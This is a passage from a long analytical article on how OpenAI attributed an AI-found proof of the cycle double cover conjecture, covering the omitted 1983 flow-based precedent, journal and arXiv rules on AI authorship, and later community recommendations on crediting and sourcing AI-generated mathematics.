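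Bloom's complaint therefore still partly holds after all five replies. OpenAI should have acknowledged that others had already used flows to build covers of every bridgeless graph. The 1983 paper and Genghua Fan's 1992 paper on sixfold covers were both natural references for this. The replies do rebut the stronger suggestion that OpenAI presented someone else's proof as its own.

### Would a human author have been faulted?

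Several mathematicians who rewrote the proof that summer didn't present the 1983 paper as a source for the proof either, so evidently not all specialists considered the paper an essential reference.

These authors were not in the same position as OpenAI, though. Geelen wrote that his notes offered "no new insights", and both he and Oum made clear that they were explaining OpenAI's argument. Readers would look for the origin of the strategy in the first paper announcing the theorem, not in these explanations. A closer comparison is *Graphs with the circuit cover property*, a 1994 paper by Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang, which proved a large special case of the conjecture and which OpenAI also cites. It cites the 1983 paper, but it concerns cycle covers more generally, so its authors had more reasons to do so.

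A human who submitted OpenAI's text to a journal would probably have been asked to add the reference. The European Mathematical Society asks referees to assess novelty, and asks editors who learn of a missing attribution after publication to respond proportionately, for example by obtaining a correction. Few people would have heard about such a request. OpenAI published the paper without a journal, so Bloom had no editor to contact and had to raise the matter in public.

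A human author would also probably not have written, as OpenAI did, that the proof was "entirely due to" one contributor. Mathematicians usually let the byline show who found a proof and use the introduction to explain what they built on. OpenAI's explicit statement about credit makes the missing precedent more noticeable.

### The lemma that an article called "AI-original"

Bloom worried that people who read only the OpenAI paper would credit the AI with the strategy. A widely read article about the proof made this kind of mistake when it called the proof's pair-labelling lemma "AI-original", although the lemma restates a standard definition.

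Lemma 2.1 in the OpenAI paper is the step from matching pairs of triples to a cycle double cover. In *Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, Zhang (2012) defines a double cover as a family of even subgraphs in which every edge belongs to exactly two of them. One gets from this definition to the lemma by naming each even subgraph and labelling every edge with the names of the two subgraphs that contain it.

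The lemma adds only that the names are binary triples, which makes it possible to do arithmetic with them in the rest of the proof. OpenAI's proof of the lemma is four sentences long, and Geelen explains in one sentence why such a labelling is equivalent to a double cover.

OpenAI did not claim that the lemma was new. But a mathematician may leave a lemma uncited because it is either new or too routine to need a reference, and a reader from outside the field cannot easily tell which. The paper also credits the whole proof to the model, so the article's conclusion was understandable.

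The mistake also drew attention away from what the model did contribute. The difficult part is Lemma 2.2, which states that the equations for matching the pairs always have a solution. Lemma 2.1 is a standard idea, and the model deserves little credit for it.

The example supports Bloom's concern, but it does not show that the reference he wanted would have prevented this error. A reader could know about the fourfold cover from 1983 and still think that the pairs were a new idea. A note that Lemma 2.1 restates the definition would have been more useful. Not everyone got the wrong impression, since Scientific American reported that the proof combined methods humans had already tried.

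### Who answers for the paper

The main publishing rules do not allow an AI tool to be an author. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts a February 2023 statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. According to the statement, AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, and they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities. The London Mathematical Society also bars AI authors, because AI tools cannot be accountable for the work.

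The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians post most of their papers before journal review, also rules out AI authors. Everyone who signs a paper there is responsible for all of it, including any incorrect references that a tool produced. The CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who post unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that do not exist or comments that the model left in the text. A missing reference leaves no such evidence, so omitting an important one would not by itself trigger the penalty.

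OpenAI published the proof itself, so the journals' rules did not apply. Weisstein (2026), in the MathWorld entry *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, notes that it had not appeared in a refereed publication as of July 2026. The rules still provide a useful standard, and OpenAI met some of them:

| What the codes ask of authors | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| List no AI tool as an author | Listed only "OpenAI" |
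| Disclose AI tools and how they contributed | Named the model and Codex, and published the prompt |
| Name the people who contributed significantly | Named nobody |
| Take full responsibility for the text, including parts written by AI | Signed as a company |
| Look for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and admit it if the search falls short | Gave ten references and no such statement |

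Naming a company in the byline avoids some of the problems with naming a model, because a company is a legal entity that can own copyright, declare a financial interest and publish a correction. Leaving out individual names may not be a breach either, because the European Mathematical Society's committee accepts that contributors may waive their right to be named. Perhaps the people at OpenAI waived it because they thought they had contributed too little to the mathematics.

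Readers of OpenAI's proof do not know who decided that its references were adequate. Other authors who used AI on this subject signed their own names, so readers know whom to ask about a missing reference. Oum disclosed that GPT-5.6 had helped with parts of the revision, and Hušek and Šámal that they had used GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable for drafts.

Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, responsibility for complete and accurate citations remains "exclusively with the human authors". By this standard, the people at OpenAI who approved the text were responsible for the missing reference, not GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which found the proof, or Codex, which wrote it up. The Decoder put Bloom's complaint under the heading "AI still doesn't cite its sources", which describes the output accurately but can make the omission seem beyond OpenAI's control.

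OpenAI chose when to publish the proof and timed it to coincide with a product release. The conjecture had been open for half a century, so the company could have waited a few more days for a graph theorist to check the introduction for missing precursors. It can still fix the omission easily, since it hosts the paper on its own site and needs to add only a sentence and a reference.

### Is the credit line accurate?

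According to OpenAI's statement on AI use, the proof is "entirely due to" GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. One objection is that people chose the conjecture and wrote the prompt, which The Decoder called "part of the solution".

Mathematicians do not usually treat this kind of help as authorship. The European Mathematical Society's committee says that supervisors may suggest a topic, discuss methods, comment on the literature and talk through possible routes to a solution without becoming authors. The published prompt gave no more mathematical help than that. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to make the model work hard enough. A student would normally thank a supervisor for such help, and OpenAI's paper has no acknowledgments. But the prompt alone does not make the credit line wrong.

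The earlier research is a bigger problem for the word "entirely". OpenAI presumably meant that no person supplied a step of the argument during the run, since such a statement is meant to separate the machine's work from that of its users. That claim is consistent with everything the company has published. But if OpenAI meant that all the ideas came from the model, the statement is false, and the paper's own citation of the 8-flow theorem is enough to disprove it. The paper includes no warning against that reading.

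The Leiden working group would object to the line for another reason. Its declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. Applied strictly, this would prevent OpenAI from crediting the model at all, which seems to go too far when no person found the decisive step. OpenAI could not truthfully name an employee as the discoverer, and readers want to know how the step was found, so it was right to disclose what the model did. It could have done so without overstating the model's originality by writing, "GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found this proof from the published prompt, using a strategy of building cycle covers from flows that goes back to Tutte and to Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger."

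The wording matters more because OpenAI sells the model it was crediting. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that publicity for new results often exaggerates the role of automated tools and undervalues the human work behind them. Leaving out a precursor makes the company's product look more inventive than it was. There is no evidence that OpenAI omitted the 1983 paper for this reason, but a company with a financial interest in who gets credit should be especially careful in describing where a proof came from.

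## How AI proofs are being credited and sourced

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Bloom or added the 1983 paper to its references. Nearly five months after his thread, there is no known version of OpenAI's paper later than the one of 10 July. A small change would be easy to miss, because OpenAI published the proof as a file on its own website and can replace it without showing what changed. Kintali posted a very similar proof on 13 July to the preprint server arXiv, which keeps a dated copy of every version.

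OpenAI has since released hundreds of other proofs and has several times changed how it presents them. Some of the practices now in use would probably have caught the missing reference, but others would not have.

### Review by outside mathematicians

When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, outside mathematicians, including Bloom, discussed the result in a companion paper. Bloom wrote there that people still play "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving this proof", Scientific American reported. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said at the time, "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

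The cycle double cover proof had no such companion. Bloom named the 1983 paper within a day of the release, so showing him the draft would probably have gotten the reference added. Another reader might have missed it, since several mathematicians who rewrote the proof did not present that paper as a source of its strategy. People asked to explain a proof do not necessarily look for its precursors, so a company that wants them to look for precursors has to ask them to do so.

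A companion paper does not change the original paper's references. Melanie Matchett Wood noticed that the unit distance proof did not credit very similar ideas, but someone who read only OpenAI's paper would not have learned this from its references.

### Accounts of how a proof was found

OpenAI published the full prompt for the cycle double cover proof but no account of how the model found it. In August it released ten results by an internal version of its model Astra, each with a narrative of the discovery but no prompts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the model wrote these narratives itself, from reasoning records that OpenAI did not publish. Willison called this "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried.

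The narratives did not prevent the kind of omission Bloom had complained about. One of the ten results lowers the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. Mathematicians prove such limits with functions named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. OpenAI's argument rewrites these functions in terms of powers of their variable, using a standard tool called the Mellin transform.

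Steve Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had used this combination in a 2016 paper. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) complained that OpenAI presented the combination as the first innovation of the new work and did not cite their paper. He noticed this after reading less than two pages.

When a model writes an account of its own work, it may report the steps of its reasoning accurately and still be wrong about which are new, because a model that recalls an idea from training usually has no record of where the idea came from. Such an account of the cycle double cover proof might have explained how the model came to put a pair of triples on each edge, but it would not necessarily have mentioned Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger.

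Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on the 2016 paper, since he saw no other explanation for the similarity between the passages. His case is more specific than Bloom's, because he identified the section of his paper that contains the idea and anyone can compare the texts. But the similarity does not prove that the model recalled the passage, because it might have tried a standard transform on a well-known class of functions without having seen anyone else do so.

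A second result in the August release, a proof by OpenAI's model that at least one group is not "sofic", had a different problem. Sofic groups are algebraic structures that simpler ones can approximate in a particular way. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the announcement, which had claimed "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" for all ten problems.

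Most people who hear of a result read only the announcement, so careful references in a 249-page paper would not have corrected their impression.

OpenAI partly responded to these complaints by changing the announcement and telling Scientific American that it would make "small updates" to the paper that week. Miller had still heard nothing from the company by 16 August. The release gave no contact address, so he had to find other ways to reach OpenAI.

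Miller told the magazine that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. He is more generous in his own note, dated 3 August, where he suggests that either OpenAI was careless or its models have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that they cannot trace their sources. He says he would like to believe the second explanation. Failing to cite a paper that is easy to find is good evidence of carelessness, but it does not show intent.

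In its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argued that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced" and that putting human authors on a proof generated by an AI system would misrepresent both. This is a reasonable answer to whether the model or OpenAI's staff should get the credit, but it leaves out the earlier researchers whose ideas the model used. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, whereas the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also makes human authors responsible for complete citations.

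### Searching for the method as well as the result

Miller reported that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first result. An hour later, OpenAI's new document ranked first. Anyone who then searched for the origin of the idea would have first found the version that didn't credit it.

A search like this differs from the usual check on an AI proof, which is a search for an earlier solution. People on Bloom's Erdős problems site do that check before they accept that a problem has been solved for the first time. It showed that a supposedly new solution to Problem 333 was not the first, but the cycle double cover proof would have passed because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

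To find the 1983 paper, someone would have had to search for the method, using terms from the finished proof rather than the problem statement. "8-flow theorem" and "cycle cover" would have been natural choices, and the Open Problem Garden page on the conjecture discusses both. OpenAI's ban on looking up solutions during the run was sensible if it wanted to test what the model could do, but the company could have searched thoroughly once the proof was finished.

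The difference between solving a problem first and devising the strategy also matters for public records of AI contributions, such as the one for the Erdős problems. An entry for the cycle double cover conjecture that recorded only that an AI system solved it first would be accurate, but it would give readers the wrong idea of where the strategy came from. The entry would also need to name the closest earlier method.

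### Recommendations from an advisory group

A larger dispute over credit followed in September, after OpenAI announced on the 8th that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The model proved that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same question, partly with OpenAI's Codex. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that they said their work might have influenced the model's output without attribution.

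Bubeck denied it, telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." He said the model had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, by totally different means, but its proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. A literature search cannot settle a case like this because the earlier work is unpublished, and only the company's records could show what reached the model.

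Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and shared understanding.

OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Wood. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stressed that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

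According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, and the group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026).

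One recommendation closely matches Bloom's complaint. It says that before releasing a proof, a company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that first introduced them, even if "the AI lab's model discovered those ideas independently". OpenAI would then have had to look for earlier work that built covers from flows whether or not its model had encountered the 1983 paper, so nobody would need to reconstruct the model's run to decide whether a citation was due.

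AGMAI accepts that today's models may not be able to attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do, but says companies must still do their best and should support the people who improve the papers afterwards. A search could still miss a source, as human searches do, but it would be clear who was responsible for looking.

### The October collection and its correction log

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems or groups of problems. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some recommendations more closely than others:

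| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Released results from an unreleased model |
| Find and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas | Set up a protocol for citations and promised better ones in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, and said it was exploring alternatives |
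| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for about 42 per cent |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems |

The last row partly addresses Bloom's remark in July that AI companies report only their successes. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call this "insanely impressive" but note that it is far below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Some of the 372 results are partial. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent.

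The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that "We know nothing about the failure rate." That is an overstatement, given the figure of 4,000. He also objected, more convincingly, that OpenAI had explained too little about its procedure for anyone to assess it scientifically.

The repository includes a public history of corrections, and OpenAI had to start making corrections immediately. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reported that a sign error caused the three withdrawals.

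A log of this kind would have let readers see, after Bloom's thread, whether and when OpenAI had added the missing reference to the 1983 paper. It would not have caught the omission, since somebody has to notice an omission before anyone can correct it. A repository that accepts comments, which AGMAI also recommends, would have let Bloom post his objection next to the paper instead of on X, where most later readers of the proof will never see it.

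### "Raw research data"

OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced three more discoveries, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to study a result. It followed their advice on how to release the results, which was different for each one.

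There is a good case for this approach, because the experts helped plan the release and could decide what their own field needed. Calling a manuscript raw data also warns readers not to expect the scholarship of a finished paper. A shepherd from graph theory might well have asked in July where the strategy of the cycle double cover proof came from.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) argued in November that the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems" two months after its first advances. Landymore's *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that AI was disrupting mathematics but said the work had to continue.

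Scientists who publish data are expected to explain how they collected it, so the comparison with raw data supports releasing more prompts and logs and does not excuse missing sources. The comparison also fits the cycle double cover proof less well than it fits a new 200-page proof that might take months for anyone to understand. Specialists understood the cycle double cover proof within days, and OpenAI presented it as a finished paper with an introduction and a history of the problem.

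AGMAI makes a similar distinction. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the traditional route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. The cycle double cover proof was short enough for that route. A referee or an audience member at a talk could have mentioned the 1983 paper.

### Authors who can explain the work

Some venues now insist that a person understand each paper they publish. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires an author of each paper submitted for 2027 to explain the work on video. The rule does not require anyone to check the references, so a paper with OpenAI's reference list could satisfy it. But OpenAI would have had to have a named person explain the proof, so viewers would have known whom to ask about its origins.

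In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians reaffirm and update their norms on attribution, and suggests that large teams list who did what, such as investigation, validation, writing and review. Where the roles are not clear, it says, the authors should collectively know the paper in detail and answer for everything it asserts, even if Lean or an AI system has checked the proof. A list of roles in OpenAI's paper would have shown whether any person had reviewed the references that Codex produced.

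Mathematicians have long given the most recognition to whoever proves a result first. The summit's report also argues that they should do so less, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort, and that papers should cite whichever reference for a result helps the reader most. These changes could weaken credit for early work. Someone who needs the cycle double cover theorem could then cite Oum's explanation for students instead of OpenAI's paper.

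AGMAI, by contrast, wants companies to cite the papers that first introduced an idea. The two proposals are compatible if authors cite the clearest proof to support a claim and the original paper, however hard to read, to give credit. If authors adopted only the summit's rule, older papers such as the 1983 one would gradually disappear from reference lists.

### Who does the checking

These practices all depend on someone having the time to do them. The October release alone contained 722 papers. Even at one working day per paper, one person would need about three years to trace their sources, and no single person knows all the fields involved. Looking for precursors can also take longer than finding the proof, as it did for Feng and colleagues with the Erdős problems.

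OpenAI estimated that the computation for its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each, and a few hours of an expert's time could easily cost more than that. A company that pays only for computation can therefore produce proofs much faster than unpaid readers can work out how they relate to earlier papers. Signal Desk wrote of the October release that the cost of checking was "landing on everyone else".

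The person most likely to notice a missing reference is often the author of the missing work, as Miller was. Relying on these authors is unfair, because they have to spend time defending their own credit and can look self-interested when they do. It also fails when they have died, left research or not seen the new paper. Bloom was not an author of the 1983 paper, and it was partly luck that someone who knew it read the proof so quickly and wrote about it in public.

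AGMAI recommends that AI companies pay for some of this work. The money would go through existing non-profit institutions experienced in distributing research funding, so the companies would not choose who examines their results. The amount would depend on how important and complex the results are. Companies could also reduce the work by releasing fewer papers at a time, or by searching for sources themselves before they publish. A company that can run thousands of agents can do such a search easily, although people would still have to judge which of the papers found deserve credit.

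Lean cannot check a proof's citations, but it can show which theorems the proof relies on and therefore should cite. If a proof uses the 8-flow theorem, for example, the Lean version has to include a proof of that theorem or state it as an assumption.

The 1983 theorem is not among those theorems because it is not a step in OpenAI's proof. Lean would accept the same file whether the model had invented the strategy or taken it from Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. Someone could cite their paper in a comment, but Lean does not check comments.
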